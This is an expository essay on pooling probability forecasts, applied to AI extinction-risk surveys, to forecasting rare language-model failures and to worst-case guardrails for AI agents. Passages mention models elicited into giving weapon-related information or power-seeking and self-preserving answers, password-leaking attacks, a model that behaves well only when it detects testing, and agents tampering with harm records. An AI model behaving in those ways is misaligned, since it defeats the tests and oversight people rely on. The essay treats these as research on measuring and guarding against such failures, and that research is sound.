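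The comparison used ordinary questions, and the Metaculus forecasts ranged only from 1 to 99 per cent. The comparison therefore cannot show which average does better when some people say 1 in 10 and others say 1 in a million.

Satopää and colleagues got the best results by extremizing, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 to correct for a group that is collectively too cautious. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse (0.430 against 0.409). It would also turn a pooled probability of 1 per cent into about 1 in 98,000.

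Another argument against the linear pool is that it ignores what a well-informed sceptic knows. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10 per cent chance and an insider gives it 0.1 per cent. The linear pool is their arithmetic mean, 5.05 per cent. If the insider's figure were 0.01 per cent instead, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 5.005 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04 to 0.33 per cent.

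Neyman and Roughgarden give a more formal justification for both pools. In their setup, a forecaster earns a score for one combined forecast and pays each of two experts half of what that expert's own forecast would earn under the same scoring rule. With the logarithmic score and experts at 10 and 0.1 per cent, a forecast of 1.04 per cent leaves a profit of 0.043 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. With the quadratic score, the mean, 5.05 per cent, guarantees the most. The choice of score therefore determines which pool their theorem supports.

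Under the logarithmic pool, unlike the linear pool, the pooled probability of extinction also depends on how the members divide probability among the other outcomes. Suppose the two experts at 10 and 0.1 per cent split the alternative into "catastrophe without extinction" and "no catastrophe". The first gives these 45 per cent each, and the second gives them 1 and 98.9 per cent. Pooling all three outcomes logarithmically raises the probability of extinction from 1.04 to 1.34 per cent, although neither expert has changed their estimate of it.

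### One very low answer

Critics of the geometric mean object that one extreme sceptic can cancel a serious warning. If one surveyor gives a cottage a 50 per cent chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it 1 in 10 trillion, the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3 million, which would make the cottage seem safe to sleep in. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 25 per cent.

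Participants in the tournament disagreed so widely that the 95th percentile of their forecasts was about 490,000 times the 5th, and nobody could identify the ones with decisive knowledge. This weakens the reply supporters can make, that two careful surveyors would rarely disagree so widely unless one knew something decisive.

The objection is strongest for decisions that depend on expected gains and losses, where the case for the mean is the same as in earthquake hazard. Using the geometric mean can reverse such a decision. Suppose an event's probability is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent, and a bet pays 80 dollars if the event happens and costs 20 if it doesn't. The mean of 25 per cent correctly implies an average gain of 5 dollars, while the geometric mean of odds, 9 per cent, implies an average loss of 11.

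One proposed compromise is to use the mean when the estimates start from rival assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds when each estimate is a person's overall view after weighing all the arguments. The mean suits rival assumptions because the weights in a weighted mean can represent each assumption's chance of being right. Epidemiologists make nearly the same distinction between alternative futures and noisy estimates of one distribution.

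It is hard to say whether the AI forecasts should be combined by averaging probabilities or odds. The participants gave overall views, which favours averaging odds. But much of their disagreement came from rival assumptions about how powerful AI will become this century, which favours averaging probabilities. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction more than quadrupled. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The mean of these is 10 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 per cent. If only one group's view of the world is right, and each is equally likely to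 be right, the combined probability is 10 per cent.

No method of averaging forecasts works in every case. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Neither can be holding the king, so the third player is certain to win, yet any average of the two forecasts is 50 per cent. As with the two warning signs of an accident, the solution is to combine the evidence itself, but people often do not know how the pieces are related, as Neyman (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*.

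### A six-step model

The order of the calculation can matter as much as the average. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions that must all hold, including that people have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act for themselves, and that making them safe proves hard. He got about 5 per cent, which he later raised. The following year a charitable foundation offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk, and named 3 per cent as low enough to change its plans.

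One entrant asked 42 people who follow the debate to estimate the probability of each step in an adapted version of the model. For each step the entrant took the geometric mean of the odds, and the product of the six results was 18.7 per cent. The entrant then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds of these 5,000 products corresponded to a probability of 1.6 per cent, and their ordinary mean was 9.65 per cent.

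| Calculation on the same 42 answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average the probabilities for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply random answers, then average the probabilities | 9.65% |
| Multiply random answers, then average the odds | 1.6% |

A model with two steps shows why. For each step, half the people give a probability of 90 per cent and half give 10. Averaging first gives 50 per cent for each step, whether by the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds, so the probability of both steps is 25 per cent. Multiplying first gives four equally likely products of 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is still 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds gives only 12.5 per cent. Most products of several uncertain steps are small, and the geometric mean of odds gives the smallest ones a lot of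 influence.

The entrant argued that the spread of the simulated products matters more than any average. About half were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher, so humanity probably lives in a low-risk world, with a small chance of living in a very dangerous one. But the survey answers do not show that such worlds exist. One person may say 50 per cent because they expect an unpredictable event to decide the matter, and another may give the same answer because they think the problem is either easy or nearly impossible.

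The random draws also break the link between one person's answers. If everyone in the two-step model gives the same answer to both steps, either 90 or 10 per cent, the only products are 81 and 1 per cent, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 per cent. Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear war, so some link between the steps is plausible.

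The argument for using the mean in the bet also applies to a funder deciding how much to spend. Using the mean would have put this survey's estimate at about 10 per cent, well above the 3 per cent threshold, whereas the entrant's headline figure was below it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate can also be too low because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

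P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed and, if it is, 1 chance in 1,000 of disaster. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. This is a linear pool with two members, the report's model and a vague alternative that covers everything the report might have missed. A logarithmic pool with the same weights would give 1.01 in a billion, as if the possibility of error hardly existed.

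A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the study's reasoning, though their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. The study had relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a universe in which their own planet had survived.

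More uncertainty could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that almost any alternative to a reported figure of 1 in a billion is higher. A small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate of 10 per cent, and it lowers one close to 100 per cent. They add that even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their own method was wrong, the 1 in a billion estimate would still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

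The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. They admit this figure is the hardest to estimate, and nobody has data on it, yet it can largely determine the answer. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help more, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail.

The formula applies to the most confident sceptics in the tournament. The 5th percentile of the AI forecasts was about 1 in a million by 2100. If a forecaster at that level allowed a 1 per cent chance that their reasoning was wrong, and accepted the experts' median of 3 per cent in that case, their estimate would become about 1 in 3,300. By the same reasoning, a forecaster at 92 per cent should lower their estimate by only about a percentage point.

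### What recent surveys publish

Surveys of AI risk differ in which average they report, and the choice can change the figure substantially. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in full in 2025, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, and that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

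The geometric mean of odds is undefined for these answers because some researchers said 0 per cent and others 100, so the calculation would multiply zero by infinity. An analyst would have to replace those answers first. The entrant with the six-step model changed them to 1 and 99 per cent, which made someone who answered 99.9 count as more certain than someone who answered 100.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience of an event at Harvard. The mean was 50.5 per cent and the median was between 40 and 60 per cent. The mean and median agree here, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

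*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean ratings of 272 experts, who assessed 24 risks from AI in late 2025 over three rounds in which they saw one another's answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars, which is far short of extinction. Assuming existing practices continue, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons.

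As with earthquake hazard, a few very high answers can lift the mean far above the median. If the ratio of mean to median were the same as among the AI researchers, the mean of 21.5 per cent would correspond to a median of about 7 per cent. The real gap between mean and median is probably smaller, because the experts could revise their answers after discussion. Saeri and colleagues warn that their means summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10 per cent is only a reference level.

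Asking forecasters about each scenario separately can avoid part of the dispute. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* described a new round of questions to experts, superforecasters and the public, including one on the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity. For many of the questions, forecasters had to consider specific scenarios of AI progress. A reader can then weight the scenarios and combine their forecasts in a linear pool, instead of averaging forecasts from people who had different futures in mind.

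Kauk put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models. Their mean answer was 10.2 per cent and their median 10.0, so the choice of average hardly matters here. The answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers', and varied less among models released since March 2026 than among earlier ones. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgements, because the models probably learned from the same published surveys and arguments, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher estimates, about 13 per cent at the top of the price range against 7 at the bottom, which copying one published figure would not explain. But asking another 241 models would add little evidence about the risk itself.

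## Rare failures of language models

Developers can test a language model directly for some dangers, such as giving instructions for a weapon. But a test covers thousands or perhaps millions of prompts, and a deployed model may answer billions. The average that matters here runs over prompts: it is the chance that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from those that users will send. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model fail half the time, and the model fails on every other prompt once in a billion. The average is

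0.000001 × 0.5 + 0.999999 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.0000005

or about 5 in 10 million. Now suppose the developer draws 1,000 prompts at random and measures the failure probability of each one exactly. The test misses the bad kind of prompt 99.9 per cent of the time and then reports 1 in a billion. At that rate, 100 million uses would probably bring no failures at all. The true rate would bring about 50.

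One test in 1,000 does include a bad prompt, and its estimate is about 1 in 2,000, which is 1,000 times too high. The average estimate over many tests is 5 in 10 million, which is correct, but almost every test gives an estimate 500 times too low. As in the earthquake logic trees, one member supplies nearly all of a linear pool's tail. Unlike the seismologists, who knew about that branch, the developer does not know that the bad kind of prompt exists. The developer would need a test of about 3 million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one bad prompt.

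### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model that refuses a request today may comply with the same request one time in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to get more out of a small test. They did not record only whether each prompt succeeded. They measured its elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and turned this into a score:

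ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that far enough up the tail

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative slope a, which is the extreme-value case with a tail index of 0. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

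ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and a straight-line extrapolation implies that it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast elicitation probability is then 0.2 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, 1.7 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000 and 6.5 per cent for the riskiest of a million.

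The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out information about making or handling it, and the researchers computed the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen over 10,000 or more. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked how many would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and they compared it with fitting a normal curve to all the scores.

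| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |
| Share of system prompts that trigger a misaligned answer | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

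The normal curve does badly because ordinary prompts determine its shape, much as ordinary days determined the Bayesian weights in the plant example. It underestimated the riskiest prompt's probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's error for the riskiest prompt from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

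An error of 47 is large, but Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The line is fitted to ten points, so one unusual prompt among them can change its slope a lot.

Testing for a single harmful sentence also misses other wordings of the same information. The researchers therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained a key term. In cases where no test prompt produced the term more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75 per cent of the time. None of the experiments extrapolated more than a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would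 take about a billion prompts.

The method would not help the developer in the opening example, because in 999 tests out of 1,000 the ten highest scores would all be 1 in a billion, with no sign of anything worse.

### Where the straight line breaks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into three parts. The first is luck in which prompts the test drew, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt, but on the logarithmic scale of the fit that prompt is on average about as rare as one in 1,800, so the fitted line climbs too fast. The second part comes from a tail that bends, and it can push the forecast either way. The third appears when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

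A test of the method used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was about 60 times too low.

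Jones and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their prompts were less varied than real users' requests. Their prompts for each substance came from one set of instructions, so the riskiest prompts in a large sample resembled the riskiest in a small one.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecaster. During training they repeatedly split a set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce

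loss = Σⱼ wⱼ (forecast of the j-th highest score − actual j-th highest score)²

where the weights w make every order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. A model can reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, for instance by raising its test scores until the forecast is right. In an early run without a safeguard, the forecast error fell while the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50. The researchers then let each prompt affect the training only when the change would lower that prompt's risk.

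The main language-model test was a game in which the model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts contained none about 87 per cent of the time, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less reduced the risk by as much, but cut the squared forecast error less than sixfold. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid, and about one layout in 670 was full of traps. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for a higher score. After a further statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26 respectively.

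The gain on real prompts was smaller. In the first attempts on the WildChat prompts, the stronger version of the training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version, designed to leave the model almost unchanged, reduced the squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2. A forecast that was 60 times too low would typically still be about 10 times too low.

Training against a measured score can also shift failures to places the score doesn't measure. Here the score covered only the first word of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those only after the first word. The trained version leaked it in none. This is good evidence that, in the password game, training did not just move the leaks past the first word. It is weak evidence about kinds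 of attack that were absent from the training prompts, because the held-out passwords faced the same kinds of attack as the others.

### Looking for the failures

Testers can also go looking for the bad prompts and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If users send prompt x with probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), then

failure rate = average, over the tester's draws, of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the model fails, 0 if not)

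Suppose the developer in the opening example, who learned nothing from 1,000 prompts, finds out what the bad prompts look like and makes them half of a new test of the same size. Each bad prompt is weighted by its share of use divided by its share of the test, which is 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. About 250 of them fail, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or 5 in 10 million. This is the correct rate, and the sampling error is roughly 5 per cent.

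*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with extrapolation on very small models, with one, two and four layers. Each method used about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate the probability that a random input makes it choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton measured using 4.3 billion random inputs.

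Their importance-sampling methods used the model's own gradients to steer towards inputs that favour the token. The main extrapolation method took the model's internal activations from the 65,000 runs, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. That produces 4.3 billion artificial cases at little cost, but it is valid only if the two parts are independent. To score an estimate q of a true probability p, they used

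loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

under which an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. On the four-layer model, the better importance-sampling method averaged 1.48, the extrapolation 2.16, and a constant guess 2.62.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester would not know the true probabilities. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the extrapolation's estimates were too high, most of all in the far tail.

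One proposed method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, multiplying the chance of passing each stage given the one before. A 1-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine stages with a 1-in-10 chance each. The staged method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than the extrapolation's. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the extrapolation did better because it errs on the high side, a bias that may be worth having for catastrophic failures.

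Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation could be useful, because it does not depend on finding a failure. They imagine a model that returns a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy if the output is treated as random.

### Pooling samples from several checkpoints

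Averaging can also combine versions of one model. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training and usually keep the last. Training depends mostly on common cases, so the tail may shift between checkpoints even after average performance has settled. In *Diachronic Sample Integration*, Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) draw equal numbers of samples from several checkpoints and estimate the tail from the combined set. They tested this on simulators of share-price movements, not on language models.

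The usual way to smooth out the noise is to average the checkpoints' weights, the numbers that define the network. The tail of the resulting network need not resemble the average of the checkpoints' tails, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the checkpoints' outputs would thin the tail, as in the five-model example, whereas pooling their samples gives a linear pool, whose tail probabilities are the average of the checkpoints'.

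The researchers used 1,000 simulated paths, 50 from each of 20 checkpoints, to estimate the loss that 65 trading strategies would exceed 5 per cent of the time, and the average loss beyond it. For a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, the error on artificial data was 3.7 per cent with pooled samples and 7.7 per cent with averaged weights. On Nasdaq data, the errors were about 11 per cent and 22 per cent, respectively. The researchers did not test averaging the outputs.

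Pooling barely helped two simulators of another type. One went from 12.1 to 11.9 per cent on the Nasdaq data, and the other from 29.9 to 28.5. As with a deep ensemble, pooling reduces only the errors that the members do not share, and neighbouring checkpoints often make similar errors. The researchers estimate that 200 checkpoints of the diffusion model were equivalent to about 190 independent ones, while 200 checkpoints of the simulator that started at 12.1 per cent were equivalent to about 30. In the simulator that started at 29.9 per cent, most checkpoints erred in the same direction.

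A 5 per cent tail is also much less extreme than a one-in-a-million failure. And pooling gives the average failure rate across models, while a developer needs the rate of the model it releases. Suppose 19 checkpoints of a language model fail once in a million uses and one fails once in 1,000. The pooled rate is about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times too high if the developer releases one of the 19 and 20 times too low if it releases the bad one. Pooling suits cases where the differences between models are noise around one true tail, as with market simulators.

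### Unsampled prompts and users who search

All forecasts from a sample of prompts assume that users will send the same mixture of prompts. Under that assumption, a test with no failures limits how common failures are likely to be. If a kind of prompt is missing from 1,000 random prompts, it probably makes up less than 0.3 per cent of use (at 95 per cent confidence), and if it is missing from a million, less than 3 in a million. But if that kind of prompt always makes the model fail, 3 in a million still allows up to 300 failures in 100 million uses.

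The limit no longer holds when the mixture changes. In the opening example, suppose people learn about the bad prompt and one use in 10,000 is now a deliberate attempt with it. The failure rate rises a hundredfold, from 5 in 10 million to 5 in 100,000, although the model is the same. Repeated attempts also make failure more likely. A prompt that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

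Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not learn from the model's answers, and left adaptive attackers and changes in how people use the model for later work. They suggest building tests from past usage or small trial releases, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. These steps help more with gradual change than with an attack nobody has tried yet.

Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two mixtures of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. In their password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts came from the other kinds. Training under the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 59, about as much as before, but only because the researchers had samples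 of the harsher attacks to train on.

Testers can avoid the assumption about the mixture by searching for failures directly, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others because the tester searched in the wrong place. It also doesn't measure how often the failures it finds will occur. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency, but only if the tester knows how likely users are to send each prompt. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they had defined the input distribution themselves.

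Wu and Hilton also consider a model that looks for signs of being tested and behaves well only when it finds them, so no sample of test prompts would reveal its bad behavior. They suggest defining a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment prompt some probability, however small, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic output on prompts drawn from it. The estimate would show whether that chance is larger than the model could produce by accident. It would not forecast how often the failure happens in use, since real prompts would follow a different distribution.

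## Using the worst plausible model instead of the average

Developers cannot test every prompt, but they can add a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from each action an AI system proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If several theories of the world fit the data and only one predicts a disaster, the average of their estimates may be low enough to let the action through. Some researchers therefore want the guardrail to use the highest estimate from any plausible theory.

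*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee. Each member holds a different theory, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If the members vote, they may outvote the one who is right and approve a harmful action. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than that estimate. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper also takes account of each theory's probability given the data, as in Bayesian model averaging.

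### The cautious bound

Let P(τ | D) be the probability of theory τ given the data D, and let h(τ) be the probability of harm from the proposed action under τ. The averaged estimate is a linear pool, the sum of P(τ | D) × h(τ) over all theories.

One cautious rule is to pick the theory with the largest product P(τ | D) × h(τ) and use its h in full. Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough data, this h is at least as large as the true theory's. By then the true theory is the most probable, so another theory can have a larger product only if its h is larger. The proof requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and it does not establish how much data is enough.

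Another rule allows the source of the data to change over time. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then, writing τ* for the true theory,

h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the theories kept

This holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's probability before any data. This is because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value.

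Both rules depend on the true theory being on the list with a starting probability above zero.

### An example with three theories

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm above 2 per cent. Theory A has a probability of 70 per cent and puts the harm at 0.01 per cent. Theory B has 25 per cent and puts it at 0.1 per cent. Theory C has 5 per cent and puts it at 20 per cent. The average is

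0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0103

or about 1 per cent, so the averaged guardrail allows the action. Theory C supplies nearly all of this figure, much as one branch can dominate the mean in an earthquake logic tree. The product rule also picks theory C but uses its full 20 per cent, and so blocks the action.

| Theories on the list | Average | Highest among theories kept, α = 0.002 | Highest among theories kept, α = 0.1 |
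|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.0% | 20% | 0.1% |
| A and B only | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If C is true, the average is about 20 times too low, and the cautious estimate with the small α is exact. If the three probabilities are also the priors, the bound holds with at least 95 per cent probability when α is 0.002. An α of 0.1 excludes theory C, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. If A is true, the cautious guardrail blocks an action that would cause harm only once in 10,000 times.

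The bottom row shows what happens if C is true but nobody thought of it. The average is about 600 times too low and the cautious estimate 200 times too low, so both guardrails allow the action. Even the cautious estimate can't exceed the risk under the worst theory on the list.

More data may not reveal that the correct theory is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only listed theories are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. When heads lead tails by ten, the probability assigned to the heads-biased theory is 98 per cent. A fair coin repeatedly produces leads this large in both directions, so the guardrail swings forever between near-certainty in one wrong theory and the other.

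A model that is right about the danger can also be dropped because it is slightly wrong about everything else. In the plant example, a guardrail with an α of 0.002 would have dropped the cautious model after 1,000 ordinary days.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, in this case ten. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined the options' average payoffs, so there were 1,024 possible theories, and the agent began by giving each the same probability. If a payoff exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the game ended, so the search for reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and blocking threshold.

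The averaged guardrail had no explosions at strict thresholds and many at loose ones. A guardrail that used the true theory also had many explosions when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per turn, since 25 turns at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The cautious guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α near zero, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50 per cent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaged guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with a small α.

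These results give little reason to prefer the worst case to a strict threshold on the average, but the test suited averaging unusually well. The true theory was always among those the agent considered, and the agent's starting probabilities matched how the researchers drew the hidden string, so the averaged probabilities were calibrated by design. For the theorem to hold with 95 per cent probability among 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00005, close to the setting at which the agent could hardly act.

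The case for using the worst plausible model is stronger when no data can distinguish two theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so their relative probabilities never change. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can treat tampering with the records as harmful before any has happened. An average would weight the possibility of such harm only according to the theories' prior probabilities.

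### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier built the worst case into the agent itself, rather than into an external guardrail. Its agent ranks models of its environment by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. In the three-theory example, a β of 0.9 would leave out theory C, and a β of 0.99 would include it.

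Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted system. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also proved that, with β high enough, the agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers never described that event. A model in which all reward stops after the event fits the past as well as a model in which nothing changes, so the agent has no reason, based on the past, to dismiss it.

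The proof again assumes that the true environment is on the list. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption mild by allowing a list of every environment that a computer program could simulate, but nobody could carry out the calculation with such a list.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an ordinary average. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts with some belief that a large loss, −L, is possible. Let p be the averaged probability that this loss begins now and never ends. The agent's expected value is then at most

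(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1)p

The mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower, which is certain once p reaches 2/(L + 1). That threshold is 0.2 per cent when L is 999 and one in a million when L is about 2 million. If the loss is large enough, an alarming model can trigger the handover even with very little weight in the average.

If L is large enough, the agent itself will never be the first to cause an event that a short program could recognise. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L that the proof requires, so the protection is weakest against disasters that are complicated to describe. This agent is simpler than the 2020 one, and it comes with a proof of how quickly it catches up with the best of several mentors. It still can't be computed exactly, it avoids good surprises along with bad ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

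*Infra-Bayesian* agents average where they have probabilities and use the worst case for ambiguity. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that an agent should not average this ambiguity away.

### Scientist AI

The next proposal from Bengio's group went back to averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. The Scientist AI estimates harm by averaging over all explanations of the data, weighted by their probability.

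Their main worry is a system that commits to a single explanation. Ordinary training can leave a neural network with any one of several explanations that fit equally well, including one that leaves out the danger. In the three-theory example, a system that used only the most probable theory would put the harm at 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the average. The proposal also applies a worst-case test to the meaning of safety rules, so the guardrail can block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of them.

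The average would catch theory C if the blocking threshold were below 1 per cent instead of at 2 per cent. But the starting probabilities favour short theories, and ten extra bits of description divide a theory's starting probability by 1,024. Detecting a danger that takes a complicated theory to describe may therefore require a far stricter threshold.

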